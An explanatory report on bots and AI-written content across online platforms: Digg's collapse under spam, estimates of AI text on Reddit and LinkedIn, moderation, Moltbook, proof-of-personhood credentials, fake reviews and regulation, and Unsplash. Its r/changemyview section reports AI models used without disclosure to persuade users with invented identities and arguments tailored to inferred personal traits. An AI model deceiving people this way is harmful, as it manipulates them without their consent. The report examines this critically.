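Spam arrived within hours of Digg's relaunch. Google ranks a page partly by the links to it from other sites, and links from old, well-known sites count for more. Spammers noticed that Digg's links still carried weight with Google, so a link there was worth posting even if no Digg user clicked it. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes a letter in which chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but that none of it was enough. On 13 March the company laid off much of its staff and took the site offline.

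9to5Mac's *You can preview the new, new Digg after its takeover by bots* (2026) describes the Digg that returned in May as a service that collects social media posts about AI by following a thousand leading voices in the field. Because the new Digg relies on a chosen list, it does not need to check whether a newly registered account belongs to a person. It also largely gives up Digg's original idea that ordinary users would pick the news together.

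### Why fake votes do more damage than fake posts

Mezzell's letter listed votes first among the things users could no longer trust. On a site that ranks posts by votes, a few fake votes can do more harm than many fake posts.

Suppose a site receives 100 posts a day and shows the ten with the most votes on its front page. A post typically needs 30 votes to get there. Five more posts from a spammer would make up about 5% of the day's total, and most readers would never see them. But if the spammer also controls 40 accounts that vote for all five, the spam fills half the front page and pushes out five posts that people had chosen.

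Readers can judge a suspicious post by its content, but they can't do this with a vote. Only the company can look for signs of fraud, such as 40 accounts that always vote within the same minute. These sites also use votes to check posts. Wikipedia relies on editors to remove bad text, while Digg relied on its readers to vote it down, so fake voters corrupted the checking as well as the content.

Fake votes then lead real users to add more. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this on a news-sharing site in an experiment published in 2013. They gave randomly chosen comments a single fake upvote as soon as the comments appeared, and the final scores of those comments were 25% higher on average.

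### Bots, or a site that few people needed

The letter gave a second reason for the closure, quoted in Messina's *Digg shuts down again*. The company wrote that it had underestimated "the gravitational pull of existing platforms" and found that people would not move without the people they already talked to. Mezzell, announcing the layoffs on social media, said Digg had not yet found "the right product-market fit", according to PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026). Singh's Reuters report also gave both causes.

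A new forum starts below the tipping point. Reddit already had more than 100 million daily users, so somebody with a question about houseplants could expect answers there within the hour. Digg had to compete for users before it had enough of them to make the site worth visiting. Many new social networks failed to do this long before AI agents existed.

Some observers doubted the bot explanation. Adam Lasnik, a former search evangelist at Google, replied to Messina that a site can mark its links so that Google ignores them, which should have removed the spammers' reward. But marking links would not have deterred anyone who wanted to promote a product to Digg's own readers, and spammers do not always check whether links are marked. On the day Digg opened to the public, a Slashdot commenter had already complained that it was full of marketing and material copied from Reddit.

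The two causes probably made each other worse, because spammers who are only a nuisance on a large site can overwhelm a small one. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts, and even 20,000 would equal 30% of the 67,000 people it had invited. Membership presumably grew after the opening, which would make the true ratio lower. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). Over the 58 days that Digg was open, that comes to 5.8 million, or less than 6% of Reddit's daily users.

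Digg could use its records to settle whether bots caused the site to fail. If the invited users were posting steadily until January and stopped after the bots came, the bots drove them away. If they were already losing interest in the autumn, the bots hastened a failure that would have happened anyway. Digg has published the number of accounts it banned but not the number of people who stayed.

### How much of Reddit comes from machines

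Estimates put the share of AI-generated text much lower on Reddit than on LinkedIn, the professional network. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) gives about 5% for Reddit and perhaps 40% for LinkedIn, but doesn't explain how the figures were calculated. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts.

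Researchers who measured Reddit directly also found low figures, though their data are older. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 large subreddits, as Reddit's forums are called, from 2022 to 2024. They kept only the nine million comments long enough for a detector to classify, and counted a comment as machine-written only when the detector labeled it so with at least 99% confidence. The monthly share of machine-written comments peaked at 8.5% in a forum for teenagers, in February 2023, and at 6.3% in one for science questions. It never passed 1.3% in the politics forum, and forums about suicide and mental health had almost none. A small fraction of users produced much of the machine-written text.

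These strict settings miss short comments and AI text that somebody has edited, so the true share was probably higher. Detectors also flag some human writing. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) labelled about 1.3% of Reddit's text as AI-written in the months before ChatGPT was released, when almost none could have been. The labelled share rose afterwards but stayed below those of Medium, a blogging site, and Quora, a question-and-answer site, through July 2024, when the data ended.

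Ibrahim and Zaki, whose work on Reddit posts appeared in the discussion of Stack Overflow, also ran detectors over 223,775 comments. They found that machine-like text had not grown faster in advice forums than in hobby forums. This comparison would not detect an equal rise in both groups.

LinkedIn members have a reason to keep using AI as long as readers respond more to AI-assisted posts. Wu and colleagues scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 for signs of AI writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared each author's posts with one another. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, which explained most of the difference. Authors who increased their use of AI over the period posted 10.7% more often in its second half, while those who cut back posted 4.5% more often. AI may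 not have caused all of the increase among authors who used it more, since someone who decides to take LinkedIn seriously might both post more and start using AI.

### What volunteer moderators do

Gilbert, a researcher who helps moderate the subreddit r/AskHistorians, credits volunteers for Reddit's lower share. Reddit doesn't forbid people to post AI-written text, so each subreddit sets its own rule. On r/AskHistorians, experts answer questions about history at length, and moderators delete anything short, glib or wrong. Reddit's voting favours early answers because they have more time to collect votes. A historian may need an evening to write a good answer, and a chatbot's answer can collect the votes in the meantime. The moderators therefore remove AI answers quickly, as they already did with jokes and one-line replies.

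Volunteers may be only part of the explanation, since LinkedIn users also write for a different purpose. A person who posts to impress employers may welcome help with the writing, while someone arguing about politics on Reddit wants to express their own opinion. La Cava and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why discussion forums had so little AI text.

Checking for AI takes time that moderators used to spend judging expertise, and it produces mistakes. Suppose a subreddit gets 10,000 comments in a month and AI wrote 500 of them. A detector that catches 80% of the AI comments and wrongly flags 1.5% of the human ones would flag 400 AI comments and about 143 human ones, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

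The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an older detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the others. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may really have come from AI. Gilbert reports that accusations of using AI on r/AskHistorians are often directed at people who learned English as a second language and people with disabilities. In one case, users accused a famous historian who had contributed for years.

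People who judge by eye make the same kind of mistake. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, where users guess whether pictures and videos are genuine. On posts whose answer the submitter knew, the community's collective verdict was right 72% of the time. Its errors leaned toward calling real things fake, and this bias grew over the year.

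### The Zurich experiment

The best-known test of undisclosed AI on Reddit took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its author a mark called a delta.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments on Reddit's r/changemyview forum without telling users or moderators. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some of the accounts posed as people with particular histories, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For part of the experiment, another model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and the researchers used those guesses to tailor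 the argument.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Inventing a life story gave the AI an advantage over honest commenters, so the result partly measures how well lying works. The figures do show that many users found the comments convincing, and users may also have failed to notice that AI wrote them.

The researchers told the moderators after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the users in late April 2025. Many users were furious that researchers had experimented on them without consent. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before it went up, and that the experiment could not have worked if people had known about it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter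 ethical review, but at first declined to block the paper. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

The reaction shows how much a forum's users can value the person as well as the argument. People who had awarded a delta were bothered to learn where the reasoning came from, even though it was no worse than when it changed their minds. Part of what had persuaded them was the experience of someone who didn't exist.

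### Whether suspicion drives people away

There is little evidence that users post less or leave because they suspect that posts come from AI. Gilbert has seen people withdraw from r/AskHistorians after moderators wrongly flagged them, and says that public accusations can have the same effect. This is a moderator's account, without a count, and it is more about people who were suspected than people who suspected others. The anger over the Zurich experiment doesn't show how many users left r/changemyview.

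The available data do not show that AI has reduced posting or engagement. Ibrahim and Zaki found no fall in posting on Reddit's advice forums after ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues found that comments they identified as machine-written received about as many votes as human ones, and in a few cases more. On LinkedIn, AI-assisted posts did better than posts written without AI.

Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought less of a message and its sender if they believed AI had helped to write it, and a study of TikTok in which labels disclosing AI reduced engagement with the labelled videos. People therefore seem to react against AI only when they recognise it. If so, a forum could fill up with machine-written comments for some time without losing users, then suddenly lose their trust after a disclosure like the one on r/changemyview. Nobody has yet measured such a loss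 of trust in a large forum.

### The "dead internet" and the share of traffic

The "dead internet theory" began as a conspiracy claim, which Fortune (2025) describes as the belief that bots and automatically generated content are taking over the online world, under an algorithm meant to suppress human activity and control the population. Few people accept the part about control, but a weaker version, that much online content no longer comes from people, has gained respectable supporters. Ohanian said on a podcast in October 2025 that much of the internet was "now just dead", and named bots and "LinkedIn slop" as examples.

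Traffic figures seem to confirm this. The security firm Imperva estimated that bots produced 51% of web traffic in 2024, and reports in 2026 have repeated the claim that they make up more than half. But in March 2026, Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, was still predicting that bot traffic would overtake human traffic, according to Shopifreaks. Each company counts the traffic that passes through its own systems and decides for itself which visits are automated, so their totals can differ.

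Traffic is the number of page requests, most of which add nothing for others to read. Suppose a forum's 1,000 human members each load 20 pages a day, for 20,000 requests in all, and write 100 comments between them. Programs that copy text for search engines and AI companies load another 30,000 pages. Bots then make up 60% of the traffic but write none of the comments. If those programs stop and one spammer's software posts 100 comments, with one request for each, bots make up about 0.5% of the traffic and write half of the comments.

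A high share of bot traffic can be a sign of substitution, where AI assistants read websites in place of people. An assistant asked to compare hotels may load 30 pages, and each counts as a bot visit. The websites lose a reader, as Wikipedia has, but this doesn't change how much of their existing text people wrote. Researchers have to sample posts, as La Cava and colleagues did, to learn how much of a forum comes from machines, and outsiders cannot sample votes in the same way.

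### Moltbook, a forum without people

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, with people invited to watch. Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums called "submolts", a design copied from Reddit. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. Meta bought the network in March 2026, the same week Digg closed.

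*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that Moltbook's interactions grew with its size at about the rate seen in human networks, but their pattern was unusual. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and on several measures Moltbook was at or beyond the edge of the human range.

Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, consider such comparisons not very useful, because agents have different motivations from people. That difference also makes Moltbook informative about forums that depend on people. An agent posts because its owner set it running. It doesn't join for the company or quit because the conversation is dull, so two million registrations are not evidence that the network is worth joining. When a human forum loses its appeal, its managers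 can tell because members leave, but Moltbook's activity could keep rising even if the site became worthless to its readers.

If 500 AI agents vote for a post about hiking boots, readers learn what language models tend to approve of, but not whether the boots leak. Some of the agents may have useful information about software, because they can test it themselves. On questions that depend on having a body, personal tastes or a past, they can only repeat or recombine what people have written.

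Moltbook, a network meant only for AI agents, also had trouble keeping people out. In early 2026 the security firm Wiz found an exposed database that would have let anyone take over the agents' accounts. The database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each. Nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent, and Moltbook had no way to identify those posts.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

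Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to one real person, ideally without revealing who. People usually prove they are real by showing their identity, but cryptography can let them prove this without revealing who they are.

An issuer first checks that someone is a person who has not registered before, for example by scanning their irises or passport. The person's phone creates a secret number and sends the issuer a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble. The issuer adds the scrambled number to a public list. When the person later joins a forum, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the secret number behind some entry on the list without revealing which entry.

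One person could still use the same secret for a hundred accounts, so the phone also calculates a code from the secret and the forum's name. A person's code is always the same on a given forum, so the forum can refuse a second account. The code is different on another forum, so the two forums cannot compare their records to find out that they share a member.

Reddit has adopted weaker measures. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced labels for permitted bots, continued removal of spam, and checks for accounts that behave like machines, according to PPC Land (2026). Most users will never see a check. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first checks would use passkeys and Face ID. A passkey is a digital key stored on a phone or computer, which its owner unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a code.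 Reddit was also considering World ID, an iris-based credential from a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Government documents are a last resort, but age-verification laws in countries such as Britain and Australia may require them.

A passkey shows that somebody probably touched a device, but not that they have only one account or that a person writes the posts. It makes large bot farms more expensive, though. If Reddit challenged 100,000 fake accounts and each check took ten seconds, the owner would need about 278 hours of labour to keep them, while a person with three fake accounts would need 30 seconds.

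Other companies have gone further in verifying users. LinkedIn gives a badge to members who confirm their identity through an outside service, and Tinder, the dating app, began a trial of World ID in Japan in 2025. Such a credential is useful on a dating app because its users intend to meet.

Stronger checks intrude more on privacy. People can change a stolen password but not their irises, and even a mathematically private credential requires an issuer to examine someone's body or papers first. Kenya suspended World's iris scanning in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there in 2024. Huffman promised that Reddit's checks would not reveal users' real identities to the company or their Reddit activity to the outside services, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. That promise matters most to people who use Reddit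 because it is anonymous, such as those asking about an abusive partner or an illness they have told nobody about. Some of them might leave rather than trust it, even though the checks are meant to protect real users.

Others cannot take part. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many people share a phone, own one too old for passkeys, or live far from any iris scanner. A site that required a strong credential from every account would exclude these people as well as bots.

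People can also rent out their credentials. If a verified account cost $5 to rent and a spammer needed 40 to reach the front page, a spam campaign would cost $200 instead of almost nothing. That would deter somebody selling a $20 gadget, but not a political campaign or a firm launching a new drug. Poor people would have the most reason to rent out their credentials. If a site then banned a rented credential, its owner might lose access permanently, because the system that stops people from opening a second account would also stop them from replacing a banned one.

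None of this deals with people who paste in a chatbot's words. LinkedIn's members mostly post under their own names, with their employers and photographs, yet its estimates of AI-written text are the highest of any site in these comparisons. A credential can stop a spammer from voting with forty accounts, which might have helped Digg. But on r/AskHistorians, a moderator would still have to read the answer and decide whether the verified person had written it.

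## Online reviews: AI-written testimony among real customers' reports

A hotel review is useful because its writer stayed at the hotel and its reader has not. Someone paid $10 to invent a stay misleads travellers as much as a chatbot does. A guest who uses a chatbot to tidy up a true complaint still tells them something they didn't know. Moderators on r/AskHistorians try to work out who wrote an answer, but travellers need to know whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel, which they can rarely tell from the text alone.

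Which?, a British consumer organisation, defines a fake review as one whose writer had no first-hand experience of the product or service. If the experience was real but the seller gave the customer an incentive to write about it, Which? calls the review misleading instead.

Businesses bought fake reviews long before language models could write them. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* (2024) describes brokers who trade reviews in private social media groups, and businesses that offer gift cards for positive reviews. A British government study from 2023 estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on shopping platforms was fake, and that most of the fakes were positive. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) points out that the one-in-ten figure includes reviews that people wrote for a reward.

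AI makes fake reviews cheap to write, but they have other costs. A broker might once have paid $2 for the text and $3 for the use of a believable account. With free text, the broker would still pay $3 for the account.

### How fakes dilute the real reviews

Suppose real customers give a good kettle five stars 80% of the time and a bad kettle five stars 30% of the time. If a shopper thinks a kettle is equally likely to be good or bad and then reads one five-star review, the odds that the kettle is good rise to 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1.

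Now suppose that sellers of both good and bad kettles add invented five-star reviews until these make up 30% of each kettle's reviews. A good kettle gets five stars in all of the invented reviews and 80% of the rest, or 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86% of the total. A bad kettle gets five stars in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%. A five-star review now favours "good" by only 86 to 51, or about 1.7 to 1.

| Invented five-star reviews, as a share of all reviews | Five-star share, good kettle | Five-star share, bad kettle | Odds after one five-star review |
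|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 37% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 30% | 86% | 51% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 65% | 1.4 to 1 |

These odds are for a shopper who knows the exact share of fake reviews and allows for it. Without fakes, three five-star reviews in a row would make this shopper about 95% sure that the kettle is good. If 30% of reviews were fake, it would take six. A shopper who doesn't know about the fakes gives too much weight to each review.

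Sellers of bad kettles have more reason than sellers of good ones to buy fake reviews. If they alone did so, and fakes made up about 71% of their reviews, good and bad kettles would both show 80% five-star reviews. Shoppers could then no longer use the stars to tell good kettles from bad, and makers of good kettles would have no way to earn a higher price, which is how adverse selection starts.

A bad product is 3.5 times as likely as a good one to get a review with fewer than five stars (70% against 20%), and this ratio stays the same however much fake praise sellers add. A careful shopper can therefore skip the praise and read the complaints. This works less well if people also invent complaints. If 10% of all reviews were invented low ratings, the ratio would fall to about 2.6.

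### One-star reviews after new AI models

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, published in September 2026, looks for signs of invented complaints on Trustpilot, a Danish site where customers rate companies. The researchers relied on Trustpilot's verified label, which marks reviews linked to a confirmed transaction or experience, rather than trying to recognise AI text. They reasoned that anyone who generates reviews in bulk would mostly post unverified ones.

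They then compared reviews from the seven days before and the seven days after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. They used a difference-in-differences design, with verified reviews as the unexposed group. The comparison covers 2.8 million reviews of about 72,000 companies, from a collection of 13.8 million.

After these dates, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ratings. The share of unverified reviews giving one star rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share giving five stars fell by 0.46 points. Verified ratings hardly changed. The fall was largest three to five days after the event and then faded. New models accounted for the fall, and price cuts alone had no clear effect.

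The effect is small. Unverified ratings were already about one star lower than verified ones, a gap about 60 times as large as the change. If the 0.34-percentage-point rise in the share of one-star reviews applied evenly to the roughly 560,000 unverified reviews from the weeks after the ten events, it would amount to about 1,900 extra one-star reviews. The total number of reviews, their length and their similarity to one another did not change measurably.

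The researchers call their estimate a lower bound on AI activity because the method detects only the response to a change, so it misses anyone who was already generating reviews with an older model and carried on. It also misses the reviews that Trustpilot caught and deleted, which the researchers put at about 6% of submissions. The estimate also understates AI activity because fake praise and fake complaints partly cancel out in the average, and replacing a human fake with an AI fake leaves the average unchanged.

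But the figure is a lower bound only if AI-written fakes caused the shift, and the data don't identify who wrote any review. Unhappy customers writing honest reviews would produce the same pattern if better chatbots made it easier for them to write long complaints. Trustpilot's filters might also have reacted to the new models. The researchers think the filters are a less likely explanation, because a change in filtering would probably have affected all companies, but the effect came in short bursts and was strongest for the companies with the fewest and the most reviews.

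If the extra complaints are fake, rival businesses may have posted them. Rivals are harder to identify than a business that posts fake praise for itself, because any of a dozen competitors could have written a given complaint. Scammers may also have posted some to extort businesses. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) describes scammers who post one-star reviews on Google Maps and demand payment to remove them. Trustpilot might also be better at catching fake praise, which would leave fake complaints overrepresented among the fake reviews it missed.

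### People and AI models as judges

Meng and colleagues tested whether readers can recognise an AI-written review. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write another 25. After studying 1,000 real reviews to learn how customers write, they instructed the model to vary the length, use slang sparingly and include about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

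They then showed all 50 reviews to 288 British adults, who knew that AI had written some of them. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They judged 66% of the real reviews and 64% of the fake ones to be real. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and more confident participants were no more accurate.

The participants were more likely to call a review fake the higher its rating, so they often mistook real positive reviews for fakes and believed fake negative ones. Readers are therefore least likely to question one-star reviews like those that appeared on Trustpilot after new models came out.

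Seven leading AI models of early 2025 did no better, scoring between 36% and 50%. They spotted only 9% of the fakes, while people spotted 36%. One of them, Grok-3, labelled every review real. The model that wrote the fakes was among the seven and identified almost none of them.

Companies that filter reviews have more information than these judges had, such as when an account opened, what else it has reviewed, and whether 30 accounts share an internet address. The models in the test were also general-purpose, with no training for the task. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a specially trained detector did well, and others in which detectors failed on text from a model they had not been trained on. Their experiment used 50 reviews from one product category, and AI writing and detection have both improved since.

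AI models that treat fake reviews as real could mislead shoppers who never read the reviews themselves. DirectorsTalk's *Trustpilot delivers strong FY25 growth with expanding margins and AI momentum* (2026) reports the company's annual results, which include an outside count that ranked Trustpilot fifth among the sites ChatGPT cited most in January 2026. If an assistant summarises a page of reviews without recognising the fakes, it can repeat their claims but leave out the spelling, dates and reviewer names that might have made a reader suspicious.

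### What the platforms remove

The large review sites publish how many reviews they remove, but count different things. Google's 2024 figure comes from its *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*, and Trustpilot's from TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*.

| Site | 2024 | 2025 | What the site counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | over 240 million | over 292 million | Reviews blocked or removed for breaking any of its rules |
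| Trustpilot | 4.5 million | 7.8 million | Reviews removed as fake |

Google published more than a billion reviews in 2025 and rejected a little over a fifth of those it received. It does not say how many of the rejected reviews were fake rather than abusive or irrelevant, or how many AI wrote.

Trustpilot's removals of fake reviews rose by 73%, while the number of reviews on the site grew by 20%. A site removes more fakes if it receives more or gets better at finding them. Trustpilot told investors that both had happened, citing a growing volume of fake reviews across the industry and more investment in detection.

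Yelp, an American site for reviews of local businesses, reports that in 2025 its software filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews that it suspected AI had written, about 2% of the 22 million submitted. The software recommended about 70% of all reviews to readers, down from 78% of the 21 million that Yelp reported for 2024. The number of recommended reviews therefore fell by roughly a million, to about 15.4 million, even though submissions rose. AI is only part of the reason, because Yelp also deleted almost 890,000 accounts that advertised fake airline phone support, along with their reviews.

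Outside companies that sell or use detection software publish their own estimates. According to ABC News, the Transparency Company examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged nearly 14% of them probably fake, and said with high confidence that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million, or about 3%. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, people would have written more than three quarters of the suspected fakes. Such companies benefit when the problem looks large. Amazon objects that outsiders can't see the behaviour patterns that reveal abuse.

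But outsiders find fakes that the sites have missed, so the number of reviews a site removes doesn't measure how many fakes remain. Kay Dean, a former federal investigator who runs a group called Fake Review Watch, told ABC News that she finds hundreds or thousands on any given day, working alone and without automation.

### Own words or AI help

Yelp requires reviewers to write their own text without outside AI tools. Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News that they accept AI help as long as the review reflects a genuine experience.

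Amazon's and Trustpilot's rule matches what makes a review worth reading. A customer who speaks little English and asks a chatbot to correct a report on a broken heater has given testimony, and Yelp's rule would exclude it. But Yelp's rule is easier to apply, because Yelp can filter a review for reading like a chatbot's work. Amazon and Trustpilot can't decide from the wording and have to find out whether the reviewer ever owned the heater.

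Yelp's approach depends on telling AI text from human text in very short reviews. The average Trustpilot review is 33 words long, and research by Balázs Kovács of Yale University, cited by ABC News, found that short texts can fool some detectors. Yelp will therefore hide some honest reviews written without a chatbot.

Reviewers can also use AI to game a site's rewards. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many AI-written reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough to earn its "Elite" badge. Pangram's software also flagged reviews at the top of Amazon's results as AI-written, and they apparently ranked there because they were long and detailed. These findings come from a detection company, but it is plausible that rankings that treat detail as a sign of care become less reliable when AI can produce it with little effort.

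Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, offer some evidence that honest reviews become less useful for recommending hotels when AI writes them up. They took a large set of TripAdvisor hotel reviews and had a language model write new text to match each guest's actual ratings, then trained hotel recommendation software on the human text, the AI text, or no text. The software worked best with human reviews and worst with no text. Training on human reviews also prepared it to handle AI text, while training on AI text left it weaker on both kinds.

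By this measure, a true review worded by a chatbot is less useful than one the guest wrote, but more useful than no review. The experiment doesn't cover fake reviews, because every text was based on a real guest's ratings. Its measure, how well a text predicts which hotels people like, may also miss the detail a traveller most wants, such as a bar under the bedroom window.

### What a verified label proves

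Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to automated fraud unless they can confirm that the reviewer bought the product. A verified-purchase label makes a fake review considerably more expensive. To get a labelled review of a $20 kettle, a seller could recruit a buyer and privately refund the $20. If the marketplace kept $3 of the sale, the kettle and postage cost $8, and the recruit wanted $5, each review would cost the seller $16. A hundred would cost $1,600, whereas a hundred unverified reviews written by a chatbot would cost almost nothing apart from the accounts.

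A verified-purchase label proves a purchase but not that the review is honest, so it doesn't stop sellers from offering gift cards for praise. It also works badly when the review site doesn't handle the sale. Yelp, for example, doesn't process restaurant bills, and a customer who paid cash or left after waiting an hour may have no receipt. Proof of personhood would not help here, because a real person can review a meal they never ate.

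Sites that showed only verified reviews would also lose many complaints. On Trustpilot, about 40% of reviews were unverified, and these gave about one star less on average than verified reviews of the same company. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* suggests that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous, and that companies may encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews. Complaints were the most informative reviews in the kettle example, so a site that hid unverified reviews to keep out fakes could become less informative.

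### The American rule against fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, it prohibits reviews that are fake or misrepresent the reviewer's experience, and reviews by insiders or relatives who don't disclose the connection. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the FTC can take offenders straight to federal court and seek penalties of more than $53,000 per violation. If a court counted each fake review as a separate violation, 200 of them could cost a business over $10 million.

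Enforcement began slowly. By late December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in one case, against Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The case mainly concerned false claims about earnings, but some of the testimonials came from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company. On 22 December the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name.

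The FTC has brought more cases in 2026. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a May complaint against Premium Home Service, which posed as a local repair business but employed no technicians. In October the agency accused Digital Forensics Corporation of defrauding victims of sexual blackmail with false promises and deceptive reviews, according to Newsroom America. Later that month the FTC (2026) sued the operators of a government-impersonation scheme that also used fake reviews. In November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over claims that included suppressing negative reviews, Newsroom America reports. The FTC can also pursue deceptive reviews under its general powers, so these cases may not all rest on the new rule.

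In each case the reviews were one part of a larger complaint. A restaurant that posts thirty chatbot-written reviews of itself is a much smaller target and harder to find.

The FTC has backed away from action against AI tools that write reviews. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of letting subscribers generate false reviews. Some had produced hundreds or more for garage-door repairers and sellers of copied designer handbags. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. The FTC later set the order aside in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Mondaq, the FTC found that the original complaint was legally inadequate and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. American law now punishes businesses that use fake reviews but allows general writing tools that can produce them.

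Review sites do not face the rule's fines, because American law doesn't hold them liable for what outsiders post. In Britain, publishers of reviews need systems to detect, investigate and remove fakes, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine them up to 10% of global turnover, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Amazon gave the regulator voluntary undertakings in June 2025. But a site that fears a large fine has reason to remove doubtful reviews, including true ones. Travers Smith's *Fake reviews* warns that businesses may push the other way, by claiming that a site penalised them wrongly and caused them serious harm.

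### Whether reviewers or shoppers withdraw

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI-written reviews lead real customers to write fewer reviews or shoppers to trust reviews less, though both are plausible. In the kettle example, a real five-star review shifts the odds by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.7 when 30% of reviews are fake, so an honest reviewer has less influence and may have less reason to write. But many people write to thank a waiter or complain about a plumber, and that motive doesn't depend much on how many other reviews are fake.

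Total submissions show no sign that people are withdrawing. Yelp's total rose slightly in 2025, and Trustpilot's rose by a fifth. But these totals include undetected fakes, and they also grow when a company enters new markets. Trustpilot's "trust" measure rose from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 in 2025, but this is the average rating on the company's own Trustpilot page, where people who have stopped trusting the site are unlikely to leave a review.

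The closest research is on the alerts that Yelp and TripAdvisor put on the pages of businesses they have caught manipulating reviews. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (Watson, 2026) studies how these alerts affect people's opinions of the business and the site, and the reviews that follow. As the title suggests, the site can benefit from exposing fraud, perhaps because readers take an alert as evidence that somebody is checking. The alerts concern fraud in general, so the study doesn't show how readers react to AI-written reviews.

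Amazon and hotel-booking sites know who bought what, so they could test whether AI-written reviews discourage real customers from writing their own. They would need to track the share of buyers who write a review, counting only verified purchases so that fakes don't inflate the figure. If 30 of every 1,000 buyers of phone chargers wrote reviews before a flood of AI fakes and 20 did afterwards, while the rate for products with few fakes stayed at 30, the fakes would probably have discouraged people. To test whether shoppers still rely on reviews, the sites could check whether a good rating raises sales as much as it used to.

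## Photograph and music platforms: AI works beside human works

People who buy stock images or play background music may care less than review readers about whether a person was involved. A hotel review is useful only if the reviewer stayed at the hotel, but a picture of a beach can illustrate a brochure whether a person or AI made it. Photographers and musicians care a great deal, since some of them depend on the income. Creators on these platforms have cut back for different reasons, and customers on one platform seem to have been better off afterwards.

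### Unsplash: photographers whose pictures trained AI

Unsplash is a site where photographers post pictures that anyone can download for free. In the summer of 2020 it released 25,000 of these pictures as a dataset for training AI systems, including commercial ones. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert et al., 2024) compares 8,298 photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures were eligible but not included. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, as a difference-in-differences comparison requires.

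After the release, photographers in the dataset uploaded about 38% fewer pictures than the comparison group's behaviour would predict. The drop was 22% for photographers with one picture in the dataset and 45% for those with several. Professionals also reacted more strongly than casual contributors, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary of the study from one researcher's business school.

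Uploads were already down 34% before August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar image generators became widely available, and were down 49% afterwards. For the first two years, hardly any AI pictures existed to compete with the photographers, so they were reacting to the use of their work or to what they expected it to lead to.

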